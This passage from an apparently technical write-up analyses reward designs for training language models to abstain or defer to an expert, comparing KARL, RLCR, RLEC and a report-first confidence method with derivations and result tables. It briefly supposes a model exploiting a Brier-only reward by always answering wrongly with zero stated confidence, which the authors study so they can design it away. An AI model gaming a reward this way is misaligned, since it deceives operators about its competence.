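| Fixed reward, λ = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

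KARL keeps more correct answers than the fixed reward and scores higher at λ = 1, but it scores lower once λ exceeds about 1.5. KARL's reward doesn't include λ, so a designer can't set it to match a chosen threshold. If a model always answers a question and is right 30% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 94% chance of including at least one correct answer. KARL will therefore nearly always penalize abstaining on that question, even though abstaining is the better choice for any λ above 0.43.

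When all first-stage questions used the simple reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Without the simple reward, the final model got only 36.0% right. The first stage may help partly by raising accuracy. Training for correctness alone took the Llama model above 50% accuracy, where answering every question no longer loses points overall at λ = 1.

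### Report first, apply the threshold later

Che and colleagues recommend taking abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c. The operator compares c with λ/(1 + λ) only at deployment and withholds the answer if c is too low. Training rewards each reply with

α·z + 1 − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and α is the weight on correctness. The average push on the report is 2(q − c), which disappears only when the report is right. Since the model always answers, there is no factor P(1 − P) to make every push vanish at once.

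The correctness term is necessary because the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. If the report is honest, so that c = q, the average squared error is q(1 − q). A model that is right 30% of the time loses 0.21 points this way. It could lose nothing by always giving a wrong answer and reporting a confidence of 0. With the correctness term, the average reward for an honest model is

(α − 1)·q + q² + 1

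and its slope in q is α − 1 + 2q. With α = 0, the slope is negative whenever q is below ½, so training would make the model worse at exactly the questions it finds hard. With α = 1, the slope is 0 at q = 0, so a model that always gets a question wrong has no incentive to start getting it right. Any α above 1 makes the slope positive everywhere.

The average over all thresholds derived earlier, ½·[z − (c − z)²], has the borderline weight of 1, as does RLCR, an existing method that trains models to state their confidence in words. This weight seems to do little harm in practice. In He and colleagues' tests, the smaller model answered 57.4% of questions correctly after RLCR and 58.2% after training on correctness alone. The larger model answered 64.2% correctly after RLCR and 64.0% after training on correctness alone.

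Che and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on the same mixture that had made it stop answering, with α = 2 and a simple linear readout for the confidence. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. The opposite outcomes on the same questions are good evidence that letting the model choose between answering and abstaining during training caused the collapse.

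When training directly on abstention does work, reporting confidence isn't clearly better. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their separate models earned more reward than a model similar to RLCR at every nonzero penalty. A comparison of RLEC with RLCR by He and colleagues used one training run for each. In the table, the shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, and the score uses the rewards scaled by 1 − p.

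| Model size | Method | Average shortfall | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | RLEC | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 4 billion | RLCR | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 0.1 points | 0.261 |
| 30 billion | RLCR | 2.5 points | 0.236 |

RLCR also reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so an operator could not use a threshold to separate answers more finely than that, whereas RLEC responded to changes of 0.01 in the target. Reported confidence lets the operator change the threshold, or recalibrate the confidence on labelled data, without retraining, but the model has to generate answers that the operator will then discard.

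### When the expert's result counts

A reward of 0 for abstaining treats the case as finished. If an expert takes over, the hand-off should earn what the expert's answer earns. With a fee of F points, deferring is worth

(1 + λ)·e(x) − λ − F

on average, and answering is worth (1 + λ)·q(x) − λ. Deferring is better when

e(x) − F/(1 + λ) > q(x)

This is the earlier rule e(x) − f > q(x), with f = F/(1 + λ). The error penalty now affects only the relative size of the fee and no longer sets a threshold on the model's confidence.

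With λ = 4 and F = 0.25, which makes f = 0.05, the three types earn:

| Type | Answer | Defer to the expert | Abstain at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |
| C | −1.25 | −1.75 | 0 |

Like Chow's rule, a model that earns 0 for a hand-off wrongly hands type C cases to the expert, whose answer is worth −1.75. If the operator is free to leave type C cases unanswered, 0 is the correct value for doing so, and abstaining is best. The model then needs separate actions for withholding an answer and for handing the case to the expert.

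Mohamadi and colleagues' cascade sends each MATH problem to the model trained with λ = 10 and, whenever a model abstains, passes the problem to the next, down to the one trained with λ = 0. The full cascade answered 90.0% of problems correctly with an average of 1.58 queries, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 answers. Without the last model, it was right on 88.5%, wrong on 6.9% and abstained on 4.6%. The last model answered that remaining 4.6%, adding about 1.4 points of correct answers and 3.1 points of wrong ones. Using it scores better than abstaining only if λ is below about 0.46.

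Rewarding the expert's result doesn't remove the obstacles in training. The push on v becomes

P(1 − P) · (1 + λ) · (q − e + f)

before adding the pull towards the base model. If deferring everything beats answering everything on average, a model with a shared signal may drift towards deferring everything, including the cases it handles better than the expert. If answering everything is better, as in the three-type example, it may stop deferring, and the factor shrinks just as much when P approaches 1.

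Normalisation can also exaggerate the effect of the fee. Suppose all deferrals in a group use the same recorded expert answer, and the model answers so rarely that the group contains only one of the model's own answers. Without a fee, the group provides no training signal when the model and the expert are both right or both wrong, and the average push has the same sign as q − e, as it should. With any fee, the model's answer gets slightly more reward than deferral in both of those cases, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this small difference to √(G − 1). Training then favours answering unless the model is wrong and the expert right in more than half of the cases. For type B, if their errors are independent, that happens in 0.30 × 0.92, or 28% of cases, so the model learns to answer even though it should defer.

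In an extension of the report-first approach, the model answers every training question and reports the probability that its own answer is correct and the probability that the expert's would be. Each probability gets its own Brier score. At deployment, the operator compares the two using the post-hoc rule of Narasimhan and colleagues. Training requires a true label and the expert's answer for every training question, but in a running system, an answer that nobody reviews can't be scored.
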